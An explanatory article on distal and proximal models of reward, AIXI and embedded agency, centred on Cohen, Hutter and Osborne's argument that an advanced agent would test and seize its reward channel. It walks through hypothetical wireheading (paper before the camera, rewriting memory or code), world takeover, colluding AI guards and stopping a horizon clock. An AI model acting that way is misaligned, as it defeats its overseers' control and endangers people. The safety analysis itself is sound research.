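# Distal and proximal models of reward, and the assumed boundary between agent and world

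## Agents, rewards and the line between agent and world

Distal and proximal models of reward are two hypotheses that a learning machine might form about where its reward comes from. Under the distal model, the reward equals the far-off quantity that the machine's designers had in mind. Under the proximal model, it equals some later link in the physical chain that reports this quantity. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that no observation can refute the proximal model, and that this gives an advanced agent a reason to take control of the reporting. They made the argument for an idealized agent that is separate from its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. A real machine is part of its world, since its processor, its camera and the cable between them are all physical objects in it.

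### The agent-environment loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. In each cycle, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. Rewards can be sparse. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time.

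In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter began with two systems that exchange signals and noted that the exchange contains no goal. They supplied one by adding another signal, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's present situation is. Every agent then has the same goal, to get more reward, and has to find out what causes it.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), places it well inside the body. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as external, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles and eyes. They also put the computation of reward outside the agent, wherever it physically happens, because it defines the agent's task.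 The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed. This is a rule for setting up a problem, and it does not physically prevent a robot from reaching the computer that calculates its reward.

An exercise in the same chapter asks the student whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one definition of a driver's actions over another. The actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to go. Jiang (2019) pointed out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that engineers can count the same pre-processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that this choice of boundary affects the value functions, which give the expected future reward from each situation.

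### World models and Bayesian updating

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the basic definitions in a very general form. Write $a_t$, $o_t$ and $r_t$ for the action, observation and reward at step $t$. The history $h_{<t}$ is the full list of these triples before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ takes a history and returns a probability for each possible action. A world model $\nu$ takes a history and an action, and returns a probability for each possible pair of next observation and reward:

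$$\nu(o_t\, r_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

A world model can be as simple as "The reward is 1 whenever the agent presses the left button." It can also be a very detailed simulation of Oxford, as long as it comes with a rule for working out from the simulated city what the agent will see and what reward it will get. A world model's predictions may depend on the whole past, so an event in the first minute can still affect them a year later.

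A policy and a world model together fix the probability of any history:

$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{\le t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k)$$

Each step contributes two factors to the product, one from the agent and one from the world, so writing the product this way already separates the agent from the world.

The agent does not know which world model is true, so it keeps a collection of them and gives each a starting weight $w(\nu)$, with all the weights adding up to 1. As experience comes in, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

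$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu) \;\propto\; w_{\text{old}}(\nu)\times\nu(o_t\, r_t \mid h_{<t}\, a_t)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the agent then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent has two models of a lever, each with a weight of one half. Under model A a pull gives a reward nine times in ten, and under model B five times in ten. After three rewarded pulls, A's weight is multiplied by 0.729 and B's by 0.125, and rescaling leaves A with about 85 per cent of the total weight.

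If two models have given the same probabilities to everything so far, their weights keep the ratio they started with, however long the history grows. Only an event on which they disagree can move it. Notice also that the policy $\pi$ has vanished from the rule. The agent's actions go into each world model as inputs, and no model gains weight by predicting them. (Some agents do treat their own actions as things to predict, using a joint distribution over actions and inputs.)

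### AIXI

Bayes' rule leaves open which world models to include and what weights to start from. AIXI, the idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, includes every environment that a computer program can generate and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line. With $x_i$ short for the pair $o_i r_i$, and the subscript $1{:}m$ for everything from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, the rule is:

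$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program, which is one possible environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the string of observations and rewards that $q$ outputs when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The condition under the last sum admits only programs whose output matches the string $x_{1:m}$. The first part of that string is what AIXI has already seen, so AIXI learns by eliminating programs that get any past observation or reward wrong. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.

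The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to $m$, the last cycle of the agent's life. The operators in front of it represent the agent's planning. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might send next, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it acts again. The leftmost operator, $\arg\max$, returns the best action instead of its score.

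Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program of 100 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110. The weight of a program of $\ell$ bits, $2^{-\ell}$, is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Hutter justifies this weighting by appeal to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest. A weight that falls with length but never reaches zero respects both. Weights would have to fall off anyway, because equal weights on infinitely many programs could not add up to 1. A program's length depends on the language, which here means the choice of machine $U$. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that translating between two such machines adds only a fixed number of bits, which theorists often ignore but which may matter in practice.

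*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI more compactly, as the policy with the highest expected reward in a mixture of all the environments, each included in proportion to its starting weight. AIXI is optimal only in this sense, and another agent may well do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it. One that Hutter describes learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

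### Alexei and Emmy

AIXI is a dualistic or Cartesian agent, named after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat the usual comparison with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not think that the game is computing him. If his character dies, he goes on choosing in the same way as before. Similarly, nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. The formula reflects this because its $\max$ operators run up to cycle $m$ in every modelled future, including those in which the computer has been destroyed.

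The same separation appears in AIXI, whose environment is a Turing machine with the agent on none of its tapes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a one-way tape on which actions arrive, another on which observations and rewards leave, and working tapes for the computation in between.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the video-game player Alexei. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is nowhere in the game. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world that she is trying to change. Emmy is an embedded agent, and several things that Alexei takes for granted are no longer available to her:

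- She is smaller than her world. Alexei can store complete hypotheses and cross out the ones that fail. Emmy cannot store even one that is accurate in every detail, so the true world is not among her hypotheses, and the guarantees of Bayesian learning that assume it is there no longer apply.
- She is made of the same parts as her world. She can therefore study and rebuild herself, perhaps in ways that spoil her original goals.
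- She has no guaranteed inputs or outputs. No label marks certain physical events as her observations and others as her actions. If the world contains a copy of her, it is unclear whether her decision moves one body or two.

Choice is also harder to define for Emmy than for Alexei. For Alexei, the world is a function from actions to results, so he can imagine taking each action and choose the best. Emmy's action is itself a fact about her world, and she will take only one. If she already knows that she will not do $A$, then $P(A)=0$, and the usual formula for the probability of a result $B$ if she did, $P(B \mid A) = P(B \,\&\, A)/P(A)$, gives 0/0, which is undefined.

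Demski and Garrabrant give a case in which the problem is more than a missing number. An agent that wants money can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it proves that the five is better, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it takes the five. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If the agent proved $S$, it would take the five and get 5, so the first half of $S$ would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent can therefore prove that if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove this can also prove $S$. So the agent finds a proof of $S$ and takes the five.

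This problem does not arise for AIXI, because no environment it considers can contain AIXI itself. All its hypotheses are computable, and AIXI is not. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings. They point to an extension by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose agents reason about whole universes that include themselves.

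### Reward channels and wireheading

AIXI's formula includes the reward $r_k$ but not how it reaches the agent. In a real machine, the reward reaches the agent's program along a physical path called the reward channel. Hutter imagined Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO controlled by AIXI, with a reward that combined its battery level, the condition of its body and marks from a teacher. Each of these has to pass through a gauge, a microphone or a keyboard before it becomes a number. For a household robot that cleans the kitchen, the reward channel might be a camera above the floor, a cable, a program that counts the crumbs in the picture, and the memory cell that stores the score.

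Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it. For example, the cleaning robot could glue a photograph of a spotless floor in front of its camera, an example used by Everitt and Hutter (2019) in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as one part of a wider category, reward hacking, which also covers agents that exploit a badly chosen measure. A robot that sweeps the crumbs under the rug is reward hacking but not wireheading, because its camera and counter still work properly.

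An earlier paper by the same pair, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, puts the difference into symbols. The world is in some state $s$. A judge looks at it and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ measures what the judge really wants. The agent receives

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ describes what the channel does to the number on the way. In a sound channel $d_s$ changes nothing. If a chess program has altered its sensors so that they always report a win, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the judge issued. An agent that maximizes the expected value of $r$ will rank such a state at the top, since $\check r$ appears nowhere in what it maximizes. The small $s$ under the $d$ is worth noticing. It makes the condition of the channel part of the state of the world, where the agent's actions can reach it. The agent itself is still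 outside.

In 2012 Hutter asked whether his agent, AIXI, would take drugs, by which he meant hack its reward system. He answered that it probably would not, because an early death would leave it little reward in the long run. Ten years later, in his paper with Cohen and Osborne, he reached a more pessimistic conclusion.

That paper's argument works only if the two models of reward are rivals. For a dualistic agent, both models predict the number that crosses the line, and they are rivals if they predict different numbers for some history and action. For the kitchen robot, it is less clear what a hypothesis about reward should predict. It could be the crumbs on the floor, the image in the camera, the count or the contents of the memory cell. The memory cell may also be part of the hardware that makes the prediction, and an action that would distinguish the hypotheses may change the agent that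 was meant to learn from the result. This leaves open whether the distal and proximal models stay distinct once the channel and the agent are both in the world.

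## The argument that an advanced agent will test where its reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* in August 2022 that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal will run into a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". Cohen explained the steps at length in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He began with a thought experiment about a box and then named six assumptions on which the conclusion depends.

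### The box and the camera

Suppose that a box has a screen that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, from 0 to 1. Nobody knows how to build such a box, but Cohen assumes it to set aside the separate problem that any real report on the state of the world might be mistaken. The natural plan is then to show the number to an agent, let the agent learn how its actions change the number, and have it choose actions that raise the number.

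To get the number from the screen into the computer, the designers point a camera at the box, run character recognition on the picture, and pass the result to the agent as its reward. Someone who cared about economic growth instead could send figures over the internet from a financial terminal, but Cohen sees no real difference, because a physical system would still be carrying a number to a machine.

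The interviewers asked why the designers could not just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he knows of no convincing way to write a program that combines an English sentence with the agent's actions and observations and picks the actions the sentence's writer intended, though he does not think it impossible. ChatGPT responds to written instructions, but its developers trained it partly on ratings of its text, and those ratings are rewards.

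The box also rules out one common explanation of what goes wrong, that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. This is the usual diagnosis of a well-known case of reward hacking, in which a program playing a boat-racing game collected bonus items instead of finishing the race. People call this specification gaming, a term Cohen told Hear This Idea he is not keen on because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have avoided the trouble. The box reports exactly what the designers want, so they have chosen the right quantity, and his argument still applies.

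After the agent has run for a while, two world models explain its record of rewards. The distal model predicts that the reward will equal the number on the box. The proximal model predicts that it will equal the number the camera records. Other models are possible, such as one on which the reward equals the number on the wire behind the character-recognition program. If nothing has come between the camera and the box, these numbers have matched at every step, so both models fit the record equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Cohen says that the two models are equally correct for an agent that never interrupts the channel.

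Cohen and colleagues write in another version of their abstract that the agent can never "disambiguate the message from the referent". A large reward is a message that something in the world has pleased the designers, and the agent may conclude that the sending of the message pleased them. The names "distal" and "proximal" come from a related puzzle in philosophy, the problem of distal content.

### Forming hypotheses and planning to test them

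Cohen's first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. To support this, he imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To score well overall, it has to use the early rounds of each game to guess what earns points and test its guesses, then use what it learned in the remaining rounds. Earlier games help it guess, for example, that a shiny yellow disc is probably a coin, but some games will still leave it unsure. Cohen thinks much economically valuable work is like this. He argues more briefly in *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news article about the paper, that if people can think of several answers to how actions lead to rewards, a very advanced agent can be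 expected to think of them too.

This assumption is stronger than it first appears. Cohen explained on the forum LessWrong (*All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*) that the agent "will do" this reasoning, not just that it could. He also regretted not making clearer that the agent reasons about how the environment gives out rewards. His critics on the forum granted that an advanced agent would form such hypotheses but disputed whether a trained system would aim at reward at all.

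The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands that information is valuable when it might change what the agent does next. In Cohen's first example, an agent that cares only about its next five rewards should not bother to find out which of two hypotheses is true if one is a billion times more likely than the other. In the second, the agent should test the hypotheses because they are comparably plausible, testing takes little effort, and the agent will be acting for a long time.

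The designers need not program this kind of planning explicitly. A training process that searches through many policies and keeps the ones that earn the most reward could also produce it, and in a neural network it might take the form of a computation that amounts to hypothesis testing. Cohen does not think every advanced agent must plan this way, and he has designed one that does not. But he had to design it that way on purpose, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally.

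Cohen uses the same two assumptions to answer a worry about agents that learn the wrong goal. For example, if a star earns the points in a game and always happens to be at the right-hand edge of the screen, an agent trained on that game may learn to go right, and fail when the star moves. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Cohen thinks it limits how capable an agent can become. A better agent would consider both that points come from reaching the star and that they come from going right. It would try the more plausible hypothesis in the new level, and switch to the other if no points came. He concedes that this is impossible in experiments where the agent stops receiving rewards after training.

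### Bias towards the distal model

The third assumption is that the agent does not consider the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal model before it sees the evidence. Otherwise, the agent could notice both models and still give the proximal one so little weight that it never acted on it. Cohen stresses that whether this assumption holds depends on the task, the environment and how the designers deliver the reward.

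Cohen expects the argument to fail for a chess program. The distal model is "I get reward when I win at chess." The proximal model has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a physical process in the computer that evaluates the result and could be interfered with. That is an enormous amount of extra detail for an agent that has only ever experienced chess positions, so a rational agent would assume the distal model and spend no time on the alternative. Cohen would say this agent still maximizes reward but is certain that only winning brings it. He accepts that other people would describe the same agent as just wanting to win at chess.

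For an agent that works in the world at large, he thinks the opposite is true. Such an agent must already model computers, cameras and infrastructure to do its job, so "the reward is the number the camera sees" takes hardly any longer to write down than "the reward is the number on the box".

AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length, so a ratio of credences can be converted into a difference in length. If the distal model has credence 0.95 and the proximal model 0.05, the ratio is 19 to 1, which corresponds to a little over four bits. A ratio of a billion to one corresponds to about thirty bits, or fewer than four characters of ordinary computer text. Describing the Earth would take far more than that, so the chess case looks safe on this measure. It is much less certain whether a few bits is the right figure for a robot with a camera. Cohen argues the point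 by example and gives no estimate for any real system.

One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference. The designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, and make clear that the rewards from those moments do not count. Cohen asked how they would make that clear. Suppose they press a button that marks the current reward as void and sends a signal to the computer. The distal model stays the same, while the proximal model becomes "the reward is the number the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". With that added condition, the proximal model still fits the training data, whatever it predicts for the moments when somebody is pressing the button.

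Each added clause might be useful, though, because it makes the proximal model longer and so less plausible. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would like people to investigate whether a series of such tricks could make an agent disregard that model altogether. Under AIXI's weighting, raising the odds in favor of the distal model from 19 to 1 to a billion to one would take about 26 more bits. The tricks would have to lengthen the proximal model by that much without changing the distal model.

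The same ambiguity can arise without rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person's actions through a recording device, infers what the person is trying to achieve, and pursues that goal. It could infer that the person acted to bring about good things (the distal model) or to get human-like actions recorded (the proximal model), which every recorded action did achieve. A machine that accepted the proximal model would seize the recorder and keep entering human-like actions. Cohen adds that an agent might find the proximal model less plausible from the start in this case, so the third assumption is somewhat weaker here.

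### The sheet of paper

The fourth assumption is that the agent can run an experiment to separate the models without giving up much reward. Cohen considers this very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find such an experiment. A chess program, however, has only about twenty moves available at a time, and it is hard to see how any sequence of pawn moves could test whether people outside the game are handing out rewards.

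In the box example, the agent can write a number on a sheet of paper and put it in front of the lens. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the paper has a 1 on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The character-recognition program reads the 1 on the paper, and the agent receives a reward of 1. If the distal model allowed no exceptions, the agent's credence in it falls to zero. If it allowed for an odd reading one time in a hundred, the agent's credence in the proximal model rises from 0.05 to about 0.84 after one test, and to more than 0.99 after a second.

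This result was almost guaranteed, because the agent's program treats whatever number arrives along the channel as reward. The piece of paper changes the number that enters the channel without changing the box. Whenever the number on the box differs from the number the camera records, the reward will match the camera's number. Of the two models, the test can therefore refute only the distal one.

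### What a test is worth

Whether the agent should run the test depends on how long it will go on acting and how strongly it believes the proximal model. For example, suppose the agent assigns credence 0.95 to the distal model and 0.05 to the proximal model. Honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step under either model. Controlling the camera earns 1 per step if the proximal model is true and nothing otherwise. The test takes one step, earns nothing, and shows conclusively which model is true.

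Over 1,000 steps, honest work earns 600. Seizing the camera without a test would earn 1,000 with probability 0.05, an average of only 50, so an agent that had to bet on one model would work honestly. If it tests first, it has 999 steps left, and it can spend them on whatever the result recommends:

$$999\times(0.95\times 0.6+0.05\times 1)=999\times 0.62=619.38$$

Testing gains about 19.4, even though the agent was 95 per cent sure that it would learn nothing useful. For a horizon of $N$ steps and a credence of $p$ in the proximal model, the gain is

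$$G=0.4\,p\,(N-1)-0.6$$

The 0.4 is the extra reward the agent gets at each later step from controlling the camera if the proximal model is true, and the 0.6 is the reward given up to run the test.

| Credence in the proximal model | Steps | Honest work only | Test first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 600 | 619.38 | 19.38 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | 2.48 | −0.52 |
| One in a billion | 1,000 | 600 | 599.40 | −0.60 |

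With five steps left, the test takes a fifth of the agent's remaining time and is not worthwhile. Cohen calls such an agent short-horizon, or myopic. He says it violates the assumption that an agent gives up little by experimenting, since the same experiment takes a larger share of the time the agent cares about. At a credence of 0.05, testing breaks even with 31 steps left and is worthwhile with more.

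The last row of the table reproduces the chess case, in which testing almost certainly loses the agent one step's reward and has almost no chance of gaining it anything. Under the formula, though, no fixed bias is large enough to rule out testing at every horizon. If the agent gives the proximal model a one-in-a-billion chance, a test is worthwhile once the horizon exceeds about 1.5 billion steps, which is nearly 48 years at one step a second. In the interview, Cohen speaks of agents that try to secure their reward for the next million years. At the same rate, an agent with that horizon would run a one-step test unless its bias against the proximal model were about 44 bits or more. What counts as a "large bias" in the third assumption therefore depends on the agent's horizon and the least reward it could give up to run a test.

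The example favors Cohen's argument in one respect, by assuming that the agent loses only one step to the test. A real agent caught covering its own camera might lose much more, because its operators could switch it off.

### From the camera to everything else

So far the agent has only held up a piece of paper. The University of Oxford article describes a variant of the cleaning robot's trick, in which a photograph of a smiling person is glued over a smile-detecting camera. Cohen and his colleagues compare what follows to heroin addiction, except that the agent's judgement is unimpaired. It can still plan, and its plans now concern anyone who might remove the photograph.

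Cohen does not think the agent would settle for modest tampering. If it did something noticeable that fell short of a takeover, people would object and shut it down, and it would lose all its later rewards. On the Hear This Idea podcast, he made the same argument about an "even more proximal" agent that overwrote the memory cell holding its reward, which would also have to make sure that nobody could interfere if it wanted to collect the maximum for a very long time.

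The agent would keep protecting its reward even after people were out of the way, because it could always use more energy to make its sensors a little safer. One of the interviewers proposed that it might just seal off its surroundings and show itself pieces of paper, and Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If a comet defence would cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would build one. People feel that spending energy is bad in itself, but a reward maximizer would not treat it that way unless someone found a way to build in that aversion.

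The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of possible actions probably has some way of taking over the world, which a sufficiently advanced agent would be likely to find. Cohen says little to support this, and he agreed with the interviewers that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. The sixth and last assumption, which he finds fairly obvious, is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at a game that can be won. He has in mind a contest over energy, in which the agent wants all of it for the fortress and people need some of it to grow food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

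Cohen thinks using other AI systems as guards would not help. Guards no more capable than people would make no difference, and much more capable ones would want to control their own rewards. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them in return for being left alone. Two equally strong agents would also have good reason to cooperate, because a single comet defence would protect them both. Designers could instead give one agent the goal of thwarting the other, but he expects that balance to collapse as soon as either gains a small advantage.

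One interviewer questioned whether the danger depends on confusion between the two models, since an agent with the right goal might also seize power to prevent interference. Cohen agreed that it might. With the magic box, however, an agent sure of the distal model would be trying to make the world as good as possible, so by definition it would use its power for that purpose. If the reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, an agent sure of the distal model would have a reason not to take over, because the person might not be satisfied with a takeover. The disaster therefore requires an agent that takes the proximal model seriously and can gain power.

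Cohen says the argument moves uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. He believes these assumptions are likely to hold in practice, and he encourages other researchers to design agents that violate at least one. His own proposal targets the fifth assumption. An operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, which can only display text on a screen and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens and the episode ends. The agent therefore gains nothing from plans that would unfold outside. A simpler measure is to have the agent maximize reward over only the next hour. Cohen warns that such an agent might find a way to stop the clock that signals the end of the hour. He says designers choosing a safe horizon should therefore ask how long stopping the clock would take, which may be much less time than conquering the world.

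## Where the argument relies on a separate agent

The argument makes four assumptions that rely on the separation between agent and world. First, there is a reward symbol that every hypothesis has to predict, since otherwise the distal and proximal models would not compete. Second, the reward channel has a last link, where a physical signal becomes an input. Third, the agent's actions are free interventions when it holds up the sheet of paper. Fourth, the experiment leaves the agent's decision rule intact, so the agent can use the result. All four hold by definition for a dualistic agent such as AIXI, but only to some degree for a physical machine.

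### A reward that every hypothesis predicts

The argument uses the shared reward symbol in its first step, where the agent compares the distal and proximal models. The agent can do this with Bayes' rule only because both models make predictions about the same number.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, defined what it takes for such a model to be about something in the world. A feature $F$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world. The number on the box is one feature, and the number in the camera's image is another. A world model $\nu$ models $F$ with its reward output if, for every sequence of actions $\alpha$, every step $t$ and every value $x$,

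$$P_{\text{world}}(F_t=x\mid \alpha_{\le t}) \;=\; P_{\nu}(r_t=x\mid \alpha_{\le t})$$

The left side is the probability that the feature really has the value $x$ after those actions, and the right side is the probability that the model assigns to a reward of $x$. The distal model satisfies the equation for the number on the box, and the proximal model does so for the number in the image. An agent that maximizes reward according to $\nu$ therefore in effect maximizes $F$. Cohen and his co-authors assume that "the state of the real world" is well defined and leave the metaphysics to others.

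The match has to hold for every sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes, so two models can fit the same record and still differ. If two world models give the same probabilities after every history and every action, then every policy has the same expected reward under both, and no choice can depend on which of them the agent believes. The ratio of their weights also never changes, so to the agent they are the same hypothesis. "The reward is the number on the box" and "the reward is the number the camera sees" would be equivalent in this way if the designers could seal the box and the camera into a block that no sequence of actions would ever open.

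The two models need not conflict if they don't share a symbol. For the kitchen robot, "the floor is dirty" and "the picture shows a clean floor" can both be true. The models conflict only if each includes the claim that its quantity is *the reward*, and if the reward is one definite number that the robot receives.

Cohen's argument does not need the special reward signal that the formula for AIXI suggests. He proposed on Hear This Idea that people avoid the word "reward" for a while, because they use it in different ways. He said the argument depends on the algorithm treating some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and on the agent being able to intervene in those observations. Such an observation could be the score at the bottom of a video game, or a user typing "perfect, that's great" to a chatbot. Every hypothesis still has to predict some observation that the agent receives,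 and Cohen adds that this observation must be physical. Which physical event it is remains open, and any claim about that is a bridge hypothesis.

### Five links and four tests

The box example has two links that matter, but a real channel has more. In a chain of five, for example, the box displays a number, the camera records an image of it, a wire carries the recognized number to the computer, a memory cell stores it, and code reads the cell and passes the result to the rest of the agent's program. This gives five hypotheses, each of which equates the reward with the value at a different link. While nobody interferes, all five values are 0.6 and all five hypotheses fit.

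The agent can break the chain in four places. In each case, it sets every later link to 1 and leaves the earlier ones at 0.6, so the program registers a reward of 1.

| Test | Neighbors it separates | Refuted (predicted 0.6) | Surviving (predicted 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sheet of paper in front of the lens | Box and image | Box | Image, wire, cell, code |
| A false signal on the wire | Image and wire | Box, image | Wire, cell, code |
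| A number written straight into the cell | Wire and cell | Box, image, wire | Cell, code |
| New code that returns 1 whatever the cell holds | Cell and code | Box, image, wire, cell | Code |

Links further apart, such as the image and the cell, come apart under any test made between them.

The paper test refutes the box hypothesis but not the other four. One of those four is the proximal model as Cohen usually states it, which a false signal on the wire would refute. In their 2022 abstract, Cohen and colleagues say that a different hypothesis cannot be refuted, namely that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers. In the five-link chain, only the hypothesis about the last link cannot be refuted, because no test can put anything between that link and the agent.

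Which link is last depends on where the agent starts. In AIXI's formula, the reward $r_k$ is a term in a sum and has no location, so the question cannot arise. In the machine, the code stores its result in another variable. Another routine adds that result to a total, and a third compares the total with other totals. Each of these steps could be a sixth or seventh link with its own hypothesis.

It is unclear what the reward was in the test in the bottom row of the table, which looks like the most efficient of the four because it would refute four hypotheses at once. The cell still holds 0.6, but the code now returns 1, and either value could be the reward. The physical facts are the same either way, but if the reward is what the code returns, the agent has learned that only the code matters. If the reward is what the cell holds, the agent has learned nothing about its reward and has started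 to misread it.

### Actions as free interventions

Holding up the paper counts as an experiment only if the agent learns nothing from the fact that it chose to do so. This is true of a dualistic agent because its policy cancels out of Bayes' rule, so it learns only from how the world responds to its actions. Cohen et al. (2021) add the condition that the policy must have given nonzero probability to every action in the history.

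A physical machine's actions have causes, and those causes may also affect the reward. For example, when the robot's processor overheats, the heat might sometimes make the arm swing a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the lens and sometimes flip the memory cell to 1. When both happen, the robot sees the paper go up and a reward of 1 arrive. An engineer would want to know what made the arm move before drawing any conclusion. A dualistic agent would attribute the reward to the paper. It cannot consider what caused its actions, because each of its world models takes the actions as inputs and contains nothing that produces them.

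This is a small worry for the paper test, because the agent can randomize, as human experimenters do. If it writes one of ten numbers on the paper each time, chosen by a process unconnected to the channel, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reward will match three times in a row by coincidence. Overheating that always writes a 1 would not explain the matches either. An embedded agent can therefore get close to a free intervention on anything well outside its own computer.

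Deciding whether to test is harder than interpreting the result, because the agent has to predict, before it has decided, what would happen if it held up the paper. A dualistic agent puts the action into each world model and reads off the prediction. An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions may be certain that it will not tamper, and then the conditional probability it needs is undefined, as in the problem of choosing between $5 and $10. What such agents can still conclude depends partly on theorems about self-prediction. The argument about distal and proximal models avoids this problem by assuming that every action the agent considers has a predicted result.

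### A test that changes the tester

In the worked example with 1,000 steps, testing first was worth 619.38 and honest work 600. The larger figure assumes that for the 999 steps after the test, the same program is running, remembers the result, still prefers more reward to less, and still picks the best action. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter say explicitly that the agent remembers getting the camera's number and not the box's. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general assumption by saying that Alexei, their video-game player, can treat himself as an indivisible atom. He may learn which game he is playing, but playing it does not change how he thinks.

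A sheet of paper does not change the computer, so it is reasonable to assume a separate agent in that case. But writing to the memory cell changes the computer's storage, and replacing the code changes the program. If a test has some chance $d$ of wrecking the agent, so that it earns nothing afterwards, testing is worth $619.38\,(1-d)$, which falls below 600 once $d$ exceeds about 3.1 per cent. An agent therefore needs to be fairly good at predicting what it would be like after an experiment on its own code.

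A dualistic agent can take at least some of this into account, since it can entertain the hypothesis that its reward is the content of a memory cell. The 2021 paper discusses this case for Cohen's agent in the sealed room. When the door opens, the rewards have already reached the computer, but they are stored in memory that later events can change. The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that would tamper with the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, "the reward is what the operator gave" and "the reward is what the computer has stored" predict the past equally well, and the agent's collection of models contains both.

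The paper's remedy is to penalize models for the memory they use. Each model has a limited tape for simulating events during an episode, and its starting weight is multiplied by a constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each extra cell on that tape. If $\beta$ is one tenth, ten more cells make the weight ten billion times smaller. A model in which outside events affect the agent's reward has to track those events, which should take more cells. If it does, the smaller $\beta$ is, the closer to certain it is that the agent will eventually plan with a model in which outside events don't affect its reward.

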